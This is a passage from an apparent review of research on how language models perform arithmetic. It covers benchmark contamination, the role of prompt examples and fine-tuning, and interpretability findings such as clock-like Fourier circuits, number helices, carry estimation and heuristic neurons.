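A more specific worry is that the test questions themselves were in the training data. The clearest check on school mathematics is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), who paid people to write 1,205 new word problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. People also solved the two sets at about the same rate.

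Some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to show larger drops (r² = 0.36), as expected if they had memorised some of it. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 per cent lower but still got more than half of GSM1k right, about as many as a Llama 2 model more than 25 times its size.

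Memorised test questions therefore explain only a few points of the score. But GSM1k rules out only the copying of particular questions. Its problems deliberately resemble those in GSM8K, so a model trained on thousands of similar problems would do well on both. The models also wrote out their working, so the scores are weak evidence of whether they can add internally. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that a GSM8K score measures understanding the question, planning the solution and doing the calculation together. GSM8K has since become too easy to separate leading models, which score above 95 per cent according to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026).

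### What the examples in a prompt contribute

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the models' apparent reasoning abilities depend on in-context learning. They also concluded that instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, improves scores without adding real reasoning. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) describe the experiments in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon models on 22 tasks, separating the effect of examples in the prompt from that of instruction tuning. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One exception tested knowledge of Hinduism, which depends on memory, and the other tested grammar with nonsense words.

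Berti and colleagues object that newer models have made these findings out of date, and cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 96.4 per cent on GSM8K. This does not answer the argument, because the score cannot show what the model would do without tuning or examples. Developers had tuned it to follow instructions, and it wrote out its steps on the test.

Arithmetic poses a harder problem for Lu and colleagues. Razeghi and colleagues cite a 2020 result in which the largest GPT-3 model solved 76.9 per cent of two-digit additions without any examples in the prompt. For smaller models, the information in the examples matters. Razeghi and colleagues gave GPT-J between 0 and 16 examples, and in some runs replaced the words "plus" and "times" with the symbol "#", so the model had to infer the operation from the examples.

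| Examples in the prompt | Addition, "plus" | Addition, "#" | Multiplication, "times" | Multiplication, "#" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | – | 5.4% | – |
| 2 | 88.2% | 7.8% | 35.9% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 91.4% | 9.8% | 39.2% | 5.7% |
| 8 | 89.6% | 19.8% | 42.9% | 9.4% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 26.2% | 40.9% | 11.0% |

Two examples raised GPT-J's accuracy on addition from almost nothing to 88 per cent, and further examples made hardly any difference. Two solved sums are too few to teach addition, so the examples presumably showed the model that a question calls for a bare number, which it already had some way of finding. With "#", accuracy on the same sums was far lower, and it kept rising as the prompt supplied more evidence about the operation. In this model, inferring a rule from examples was therefore a separate and much weaker ability than applying a rule it recognised by name.

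In-context learning therefore explains when a model will display its arithmetic, but not how it does the arithmetic. An induction head that copies earlier text cannot by itself produce a total that appears nowhere in the prompt. In-context learning also needs to be explained. Krakauer and colleagues describe the argument as depending on this ability improving predictably as models grow. Yet by Olsson and colleagues' measure, small and large models benefit about equally from earlier text. If larger models make better use of solved examples, they must have gained something that this measure does not detect, and that gain would still need an explanation.

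### Abilities that fine-tuning brings out

A score near zero does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because the prompt may have failed to bring it out. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, compared prompting with fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further on solved examples of one task. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The four tasks were GSM8K, MMLU, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical.

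When the researchers only prompted the models, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints stayed at or very near chance on all four tasks, while the larger models rose above it before the end of training. Fine-tuned models followed a curve of the same shape, flat and then rising, but the rise began at a higher pre-training loss, which means in weaker models. More fine-tuning examples moved the starting point further. Snell and colleagues describe each curve by

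performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pre-training loss, E is the loss at which improvement begins, B is the score before that point and A is the slope after it. With D fine-tuning examples, the starting point is

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where the researchers fit k, α and C to the data. They then reduce D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which treats prompting as fine-tuning on very little data. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, they predicted where prompted models would begin to succeed, to within 0.1 nats of loss on every task.

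They repeated the exercise with weaker checkpoints to see how early a prediction could succeed. The earliest successful predictions used models trained with less computation than the first model to succeed on each benchmark: 4.3 times less for MMLU, 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. An ability that looks unpredictable from small models' prompted scores can be partly predictable from the same models after fine-tuning, though not far ahead in training computation.

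It is unclear whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates one. Snell and colleagues leave open whether it brings out something latent or speeds up a change that pre-training would have made later. Models keep benefiting from more examples, which suggests that fine-tuning teaches them something, because a model that only needed to learn the answer format should stop benefiting fairly soon. But fine-tuning gave the weakest checkpoints only a small boost, which the researchers attribute to trivial habits such as guessing common answers. Always giving the most common answer in the GSM8K training set scores 2.6 per cent. So fine-tuning on these tasks seems to work only once pre-training has supplied something to build on.

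### Models that developers train on mathematics

The phrase "without explicit training" is hard to apply to leading models in 2026, because developers deliberately train them to get calculations right in a further stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics. In this stage, a model writes out attempts at problems, and training makes the rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. Ni explains that the standard method rewards only a correct final answer, while a variant called a process reward model scores each intermediate step and makes arithmetic more reliable. The resulting reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and many can call a calculator or run code. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) observes that this reliance on tools increasingly overshadows research on what models can calculate by themselves.

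Training on mathematics has not made long addition reliable. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of random numbers with between 1 and 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most models already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually ran a short Python script. Its remaining errors came from failing to use the tool or miscopying the result.

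The mistakes are good evidence that the models were not reciting stored sums. In many wrong answers, at least the first six digits matched the total produced by shifting one number sideways before adding. For 555,555 + 123,456, such an answer might begin 567900, the opening digits of 5,555,550 + 123,456. A random answer would match like this about 0.002 per cent of the time. In other errors, the models failed to carry correctly in columns that added up to 9 or 10. Together, the two types account for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Both are what one would expect from a calculation that goes wrong at a particular step.

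The models may still have worked through intermediate steps before answering. An instruction to write just the answer controls only the visible reply, and a reasoning model can work through a sum in hidden text first. Bie and colleagues do not report turning off this hidden reasoning.

In a stricter test, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models prompts of the form "23 × 18 =" and limited output to 10 tokens, which left almost no room for working. On 16,991 multiplications of one- to four-digit numbers, accuracy ranged from 25.0 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8 per cent for Qwen3.5-0.8B. The larger Qwen3.5-2B scored 56.4 per cent, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in mathematics, scored 50.4 per cent. Accuracy at direct multiplication did not reliably increase with size or mathematical training.

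Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1 per cent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit still had the correct parity 92.7 per cent of the time, against about 44 per cent by chance. This suggests partial calculation, although Llama and Gemma did not show the same pattern. The test is cleaner than Bie and colleagues' in that the models could not write out steps, but it does not show what they had seen in training. More than half the problems come from the 8,991 products of one- and two-digit numbers, which could all appear in a training text, and researchers cannot tell from a model's weights what text it was trained on.

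### Where the claim can still be tested

One way to be certain that a model has not seen arithmetic is to remove it from the training text. *Nothing from Something* (2026) filtered arithmetic and mathematical symbols out of a collection of web pages, trained a language model on the rest, and then taught the model arithmetic separately. Such an experiment can show whether learning language makes it easier to learn to calculate, but not whether a model picks up calculation from ordinary text.

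The most useful models for that question are older, smaller ones, such as GPT-J and GPT-Neo, whose training text is public and whose developers stopped after next-token prediction. A fair test would use sums that a search of their training text, the Pile, does not find, balance common and rare numbers, and require an immediate answer. A test of rule induction also needs an unfamiliar symbol, like the "#" in Razeghi and colleagues' prompts, so that the model cannot identify the rule by name. With models that have saved checkpoints, such as OpenLLaMA, researchers can also find out when during training an ability first responds to prompting or fine-tuning. A 2026 flagship model's score on word problems cannot test the claim, because its developers trained it to solve them.

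## How models add: numbers represented as rotations

The most complete account of how a transformer adds comes from a network far smaller than any language model. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out its procedure from the weights (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, where totals start again from zero at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Other researchers have since found parts of the same procedure in pre-trained language models, though the evidence there is less complete.

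### Adding on a clock face

The network received two numbers followed by an equals sign. Each number from 0 to 112 had its own token, and nothing in the input indicated that 7 comes after 6. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

The network learned to place the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle, with each number a at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The network adds two numbers by adding their angles, which takes three steps.

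1. The embedding, which turns each token into its starting vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).

2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

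A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The network computed these scores at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and summed them to produce each candidate's logit.

The procedure is easy to follow by hand with a clock of only seven hours, on which 5 + 4 gives 2. With k = 1, each number takes up 51.4 degrees, so 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. Together they make one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. The network has only cosines and sines to work with, about (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. The identities give

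cosine of the total: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sine of the total: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

and these are the coordinates of 2. The candidates then score as follows.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
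| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The correct answer scores highest at either frequency, but adding the two scores increases its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency would leave almost no lead. At k = 1, the numbers next to the correct answer score 0.998. At k = 52, those same numbers score −0.97, but the numbers 50 places away score 0.998. Adding the scores helps because wrong answers that score close to the correct one at one frequency tend to score low at another.

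Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation and found the circuit both necessary and sufficient. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions in the MLP layer's output that carry the sines and cosines made the network perform worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

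### What grew before test accuracy rose

The network also showed grokking, generalisation that appears long after a model has fitted its training data. It soon got all the training sums right, but its accuracy on the test sums stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100 per cent. The test loss, a continuous score, also fell suddenly, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the jump.

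Because the researchers knew the finished circuit, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss computed from only the five key frequencies in the logits, and it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after removing those frequencies from the logits. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit.

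| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit grew for about 8,000 epochs without improving the test scores. Nanda and colleagues attribute the late jump in those scores to weight decay, which continually shrinks the network's weights during training. Once the circuit worked, the memorised answers were unnecessary, and weight decay removed them. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, and training and test loss fell sharply together.

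Such measures are of limited use for forecasting abilities because, as Barez and colleagues note, researchers derive them from a finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

### Where a language model does the sum

Totals in ordinary text do not wrap around at 113, so a language model trained on it might add quite differently. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, first established where in the model the arithmetic happens. They asked GPT-J arithmetic questions about numbers up to 300, with two solved examples in each prompt. They then took the output of one attention or MLP layer at one position for one question, patched it into the model's run on another question with different numbers, and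 measured how far the model's probabilities moved towards the first question's answer. They repeated this for each layer in turn.

Patching had large effects at the positions of the two numbers in the first MLP layer, and at the last position in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20. This suggests that attention brings the numbers to the end of the prompt, where MLP layers turn them into an answer.

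To check this, the researchers used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the two numbers should still have an effect in this test, because the numbers differ, but one that carries the answer should not. When the answers differed, the MLP layers in the second half of GPT-J, at the last position, accounted for 40.2 per cent of the effect of all MLP layers, measured on a logarithmic scale. When the answers were the same, their share fell to 4.4 per cent. The effect of the attention layers hardly changed. Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, LLaMA with 7 billion and a LLaMA model fine-tuned on arithmetic showed the same fall.

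The answer being a number does not by itself explain why the late MLP layers mattered. Their share was 8.7 per cent when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt, as in a question about how many of some item Paul has, and 4.2 per cent for factual questions.

Stolfo and colleagues also found that this pattern appeared when they fine-tuned the Pythia model on problems with three numbers. The model's accuracy rose to about 40 per cent, and the late MLP layers' share of the effect rose from 13.5 to 24.7 per cent. However, the layers' share with the answer held fixed also doubled, from 6.7 to 13.6 per cent, so part of the increase was unrelated to producing the result.

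These experiments are causal evidence about location, but they do not reveal what form the numbers take inside the model.

### Approximate size and exact remainder

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for that form in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to add pairs of numbers up to 260, and it got 99.74 per cent of unseen sums right. They converted each layer's output into scores for all the possible answers, then used Fourier analysis to break the pattern of scores into waves. A wave with a period of 10, for example, raises the score of every tenth number.

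The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93 = 108, MLP layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, while attention layer 40 produced mainly waves with periods of 5 and 10. Much longer waves raised the scores of all numbers of roughly the right size. If the long waves place the answer within a few units of 108 and the short ones indicate that it ends in 8, the answer must be 108.

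To test whether the model uses these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of its layers.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.7% correct |
| Long (approximate size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The mistakes also changed as expected. Removing long waves from the MLP layers made answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still correct. Removing short waves from the attention layers made answers wrong by less than 6. This is good causal evidence that GPT-2-XL combines an approximate size with an exact remainder, at least after fine-tuning.

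The evidence is weaker for models that were given only a prompt. GPT-J and Phi-2 produced similar waves when the prompt contained four solved examples, but the researchers did not report filtering the waves out. Most of the two models' wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 (93 per cent for GPT-J and 73 per cent for Phi-2), as were all of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals are not public. We would expect such errors from a model that works out the last digit separately from the answer's size, but a model that added column by column and sometimes lost a carry would make them too.

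### What pre-training contributes

The short waves come from pre-training. In pre-trained GPT-2-XL, the vectors for number tokens already contain components with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and other pre-trained models have similar ones. These components did not appear when Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random initial weights. That model reached 94.44 per cent accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one, as they would be if it had computed only the answer's approximate size.

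They then supplied the missing part by giving GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, number vectors from a pre-trained model and leaving all its other weights random. It learned addition faster than when trained from scratch, and its accuracy rose from 53.95 per cent to 100 per cent with each of five seeds.

The experiment shows that ordinary text, most of which is not arithmetic, can give a model number vectors that make addition much easier to learn. It is less clear whether the periodic components of the transplanted vectors were responsible. Numbers of similar size cluster together, so the vectors also contain information about size, and the experiment does not separate the two.

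### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a similar structure in three models without fine-tuning them. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent.

They propose that the residual stream at the position of a number a is approximately

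helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix, fitted to the model's activations, that places these nine quantities in the residual stream. With one period, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix, like the steps of a spiral staircase: they go round a circle while also moving steadily in one direction. With four periods, four circles share that direction.

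Adding 36 and 59 would then mean turning four dials at once.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, without full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 steps of 3.6° |

All four dial readings fit 95. They also fit 195, but the part of the code that increases steadily with the number can distinguish the two.

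To test whether GPT-J uses this code, the researchers gave it a sum with a different first number, patched in the helix for the original number, and measured how much this raised the logit of the original answer. Patching in the real activation raised it by 8.34 at the best layer, and the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress the activation, raised it by 6.13 with the same number of dimensions, and a polynomial in the first number raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Deleting the helix's directions from the residual stream did about as much damage as deleting the whole activation.

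The helix captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition. It also works well for subtracting 23, but does worse than principal component analysis for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The model must also represent numbers in some way that the helix doesn't capture.

### From two helices to an answer

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the total, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads account for 84 per cent of the heads' total effect. The model can still complete 80 per cent of the prompts when all but about 1 per cent of its neurons are fixed at their average values.

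This split between layers agrees with Stolfo and colleagues' results and makes them more precise. When they changed the numbers in a problem so that the answer also changed, MLP layers 19 and 20 had the largest effect. The largest effect came from layers 14 to 18 when the numbers changed but the answer stayed the same. If layers 14 to 18 compute the total from the two numbers, they should respond to new numbers even when the total is unchanged. The layers around 20 may therefore be where GPT-J starts converting the total into an answer, rather than where it adds.

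Kantamneni and Tegmark show that two helices go into layers 14 to 18 and a helix for the total comes out, but they do not show how the neurons combine the two, which is the central step. They suspect that the neurons use the trigonometric identities, as in Nanda and colleagues' network, but could not isolate that calculation in GPT-J. They also point out that some one-layer networks trained on modular addition use a different method, the "Pizza" algorithm, on the same circles, so finding circles in a model does not show which calculation it performs on them.

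The models may also use methods other than rotation. The helix for the total has a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that it could be one of several methods working together. A competing interpretation of the same three models is that their neurons implement many partial rules and no general algorithm.

### Reading a shape and showing that a model uses it

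Similar number codes appear in many models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number vectors of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all eight had the same 63 dominant frequencies. Vectors for randomly chosen other tokens did not show this agreement. Probes built from sine waves also recovered numbers from ordinary sentences on topics such as medicine and cooking, with more than 90 per cent accuracy in most of the layers tested.

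This agreement makes it unlikely that the waves are an accident of one model's training, but it doesn't show that the models use them. Štefánik and colleagues provide evidence that they do, reporting that strengthening the wave pattern inside models can reduce their arithmetic errors.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined how often a readable shape passes stricter tests. They used the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had found the helix, and studied two-digit addition and multiplication at the equals sign. For each quantity, such as a carry or the last digit of the answer, they asked four questions:

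- Can a probe detect it?
- Do the activations form a definite shape?
- Does the shape belong to that quantity or to a related one?
- Does the output change when researchers intervene on the shape?

The third question matters because quantities in arithmetic depend on one another. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit might be detecting 21 instead. Kumar and colleagues therefore removed the related quantities from the activations and checked whether the evidence for the shape got stronger or weaker.

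Probes detected the quantity in the unadjusted activations for 89 per cent of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity. Where the evidence strongly favoured one shape, it was always either a helix whose radius changes with the number or a torus (the surface of a ring), both of which are refinements of the earlier helix. But 81 per cent of the shapes appeared to come from a related quantity, and only 46 of 1,330 cases passed all four tests.

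The low count reflects how researchers label the shapes more than whether models use them. Shapes that came from related quantities affected the output about as often as the others. Intervening on the shape alone kept about 61 per cent of the effect of intervening on everything the probe had found. The third test is also designed in a way that a quantity fully determined by another, like the final 1 above, tends to fail. The number helix thus remains relevant to the models' answers, but a probe for "the carry" or "the last digit" is weak evidence that a model represents that quantity separately.

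### Sums that need carrying

The studies of GPT-J used numbers small enough to fit into one token. With three-digit sums, a model still has to get several digits right, even if it produces them all at once. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) studies these sums in Llama-3-8B, which writes any answer up to 999 as one token.

Yan replaced the residual stream at the last position with one from another sum. Doing this at layer 16 or earlier did not change the model's answer to that of the other sum, but doing it at layer 17 or later always did. Removing all attention from layer 18 onwards left at least 99.9 per cent of the answers correct. So the model moves the information it needs to the last position by about halfway through its layers, then finishes the sum there without attending to earlier positions. In GPT-J, by contrast, a few late attention heads help write the answer, which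 suggests that the two models divide the computation differently.

Yan also edited single digits, for example changing the residual stream so that an answer of 423 became 453. The direction that changed the tens digit in numbers starting with 4 generally failed in numbers starting with another digit. Applying a rotation learned from the data made it work again, but random rotations did not. These edits are causal evidence. They are compatible with the helix but do not test it, because the rotation converts between two sets of digit directions instead of moving a number around a circle.

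Longer numbers usually take several tokens, and models write them from left to right. To write the first digit of a total, a model has to know what will carry over from columns it has not yet written. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

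Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. For the hundreds digit, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, and with the carry this gives the 6 of 651.

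If the model's estimate of Φ is noisy, the model should make most of its mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number, and the wrong digits should be off by one. Wen and colleagues found both patterns. The account also fits the carrying errors that Bie and colleagues observed in leading models, which occurred in columns adding up to 9 or 10.

However, their evidence for the internal quantity comes from probes and two-dimensional maps of the activations. They used the decoded values to detect and correct wrong answers, which confirms that the model often holds the right information when it errs, but does not prove that it calculates its carries from Φ.

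### A newer model in which circles explain less

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether internal representations cause a model's answers. It studied Gemma4-12B-it, which accepts images as well as text and writes numbers one digit at a time. The model added and subtracted numbers below 100, either typed or shown in a picture, without writing out intermediate steps. For each combination of operation and format, the researchers searched for 22 directions in the residual stream where swapping values between two problems would make the model give the other problem's answer. The swap produced the complete target answer 69 to 86 per cent of the time.

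Directions found with typed sums worked only partly on pictures of sums, and vice versa. On average, they recovered 53.2 per cent of the effect of directions found with the format being tested. A single rotation and change of scale raised this to 91.4 per cent. The model therefore arranges numbers in much the same pattern for both formats, but along different directions.

Of the 22 directions, 13 have no direct influence on which digit the model writes next. Swapping the number in those 13 barely affected the current digit when both answers began with the same digit, but it changed the following digit to the other answer's in 77.6 per cent of cases. Gemma therefore holds information about the second digit before it writes the first. Juan and colleagues found the same results in a second model, Ministral-3-14B.

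The circles accounted for much less of the effect in Gemma than in older models. The 11 directions that best matched the periodic waves recovered only 23 per cent of the full effect, compared with 84 per cent in Llama3.1-8B. Juan and colleagues measured Gemma at layer 43 of 48, close to the output, so periodic codes could play a larger part in the earlier layers, where Gemma works out the sum.

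## How models add: many partial rules instead of one algorithm

The helix describes how a model represents numbers, but not what individual neurons do with them. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the neurons and concluded that language models add with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, none of which can solve a sum alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix in two of the paper's four models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A third, Llama3-8B, preceded the Llama model they studied.

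### From the whole model to a few neurons

The researchers gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and no solved examples. They kept only the problems a model got right. To find the circuit, they patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time, much as Stolfo and colleagues had.

In Llama3-8B, six attention heads are enough for addition. Three of them are used in all four operations and copy the first number, the operation sign and the second number to the last position, one head for each. MLP layers produce the answer from about halfway through the model, and a probe can read it at the last position from layer 16 of 32. When researchers fixed everything outside this circuit of heads and MLP layers at its average output, the model kept 96 per cent of its performance, as measured by the logit of the correct answer.

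They then divided the MLP layers into neurons. The output of an MLP layer is a sum

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where aᵢ is how strongly neuron i is active on the current problem and vᵢ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to keep most of the performance.

### What a heuristic neuron does

Nikankin and colleagues recorded the activation of each of these neurons for every pair of numbers to see when the neuron fires. They also converted the neuron's vector into logits for number tokens to see which answers it promotes. Many of the neurons followed a recognisable rule.

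| Layer | Operation | The neuron fires when | Numbers it promotes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Addition | The total is roughly 240 to 270 | 254, 255, 253 |
| 31 | Addition | The total has 6 as its tens digit | 164, 163, 464 |
| 17 | Addition | A number being added ends in 2 or 7 | 2, 542, 792 |
| 29 | Subtraction | The result is divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288 |
| 30 | Subtraction | The two numbers are equal | 0, 000, 006 |

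A heuristic neuron fires when a number in the problem, or the result, falls in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number, or matches a pattern of digits. Neurons that respond to the result usually promote matching answers directly, while those that respond to only one of the numbers often supply information to later layers.

An automatic procedure assigned a rule to a neuron if the rule covered more than 60 per cent of the problems that activated the neuron most. By this standard, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. The standard is fairly loose, because the procedure could choose among hundreds of rules, and the researchers drew up the list after looking at the neurons.

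### Adding up to an answer

Each rule allows many answers, but together the rules can narrow them to one. In a simplified example for 187 + 67 = 254, only four rules apply, and each adds the same amount to the logit of every number that satisfies it.

| Candidate | Between 240 and 270 | Tens digit is 5 | Remainder 4 after division by 5 | Even | Rules matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 244 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
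| **254** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| 255 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 259 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| 354 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

Only 254 matches all four rules. If each rule adds 2 to the logit of every number that matches it, 254 is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as any candidate that matches three. A real model uses many more neurons with unequal effects, so it can often still produce the right answer when one fails.

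Nikankin and colleagues tested this in two ablations. In the first, they removed all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy on problems covered by the rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, a larger drop than on other problems. In the second, they identified the rules that should apply to a particular problem and removed the neurons that best matched them. This damaged the answer much more than removing the same number of neurons with rules that did not apply. The second result is the stronger evidence because it shows that the labels predict which neurons a given problem depends on.

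The labels explain errors less well. On average, more neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected errors where too few rules applied. The neurons' total contribution to the correct logit was slightly lower on the problems it got wrong. Evidently, a model can have rules for a problem and still get it wrong if the neurons promote the correct answer too weakly.

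### How 36 + 59 becomes 95

Researchers traced partial rules working together in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 language model from Anthropic. They used a substitute network that imitates the model's MLP layers with units that are easier to interpret than neurons. For 36 + 59, they found two main paths. One uses the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate that the total is near 92. The other responds to a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 by promoting totals ending in 5. Together, they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

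This procedure uses the estimate of the sum's size instead of carrying a 1, and the answer will be right as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

The unit for "6 plus 9" resembles an entry in a table of one-digit sums, and there is a mathematical reason why such a step is needed. An ordinary neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the result is above zero. Suppose the first number a contributes f(a) and the second number b contributes g(b). Then

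[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

A neuron that fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 makes the left side positive, so it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore cannot go directly from the two numbers to a neuron for "the total is 5". It first needs units for particular pairs, which later layers can combine. (Llama's neurons, which multiply two such sums together, are not subject to this limit.)

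Interventions largely confirmed the two paths. Suppressing the unit for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if both numbers ended in 9, and left the tens digit the same. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when the same reasoning predicts 92. The substitute network reproduces the MLP layers with an average error of about 22 per cent, so the traced paths are probably incomplete.

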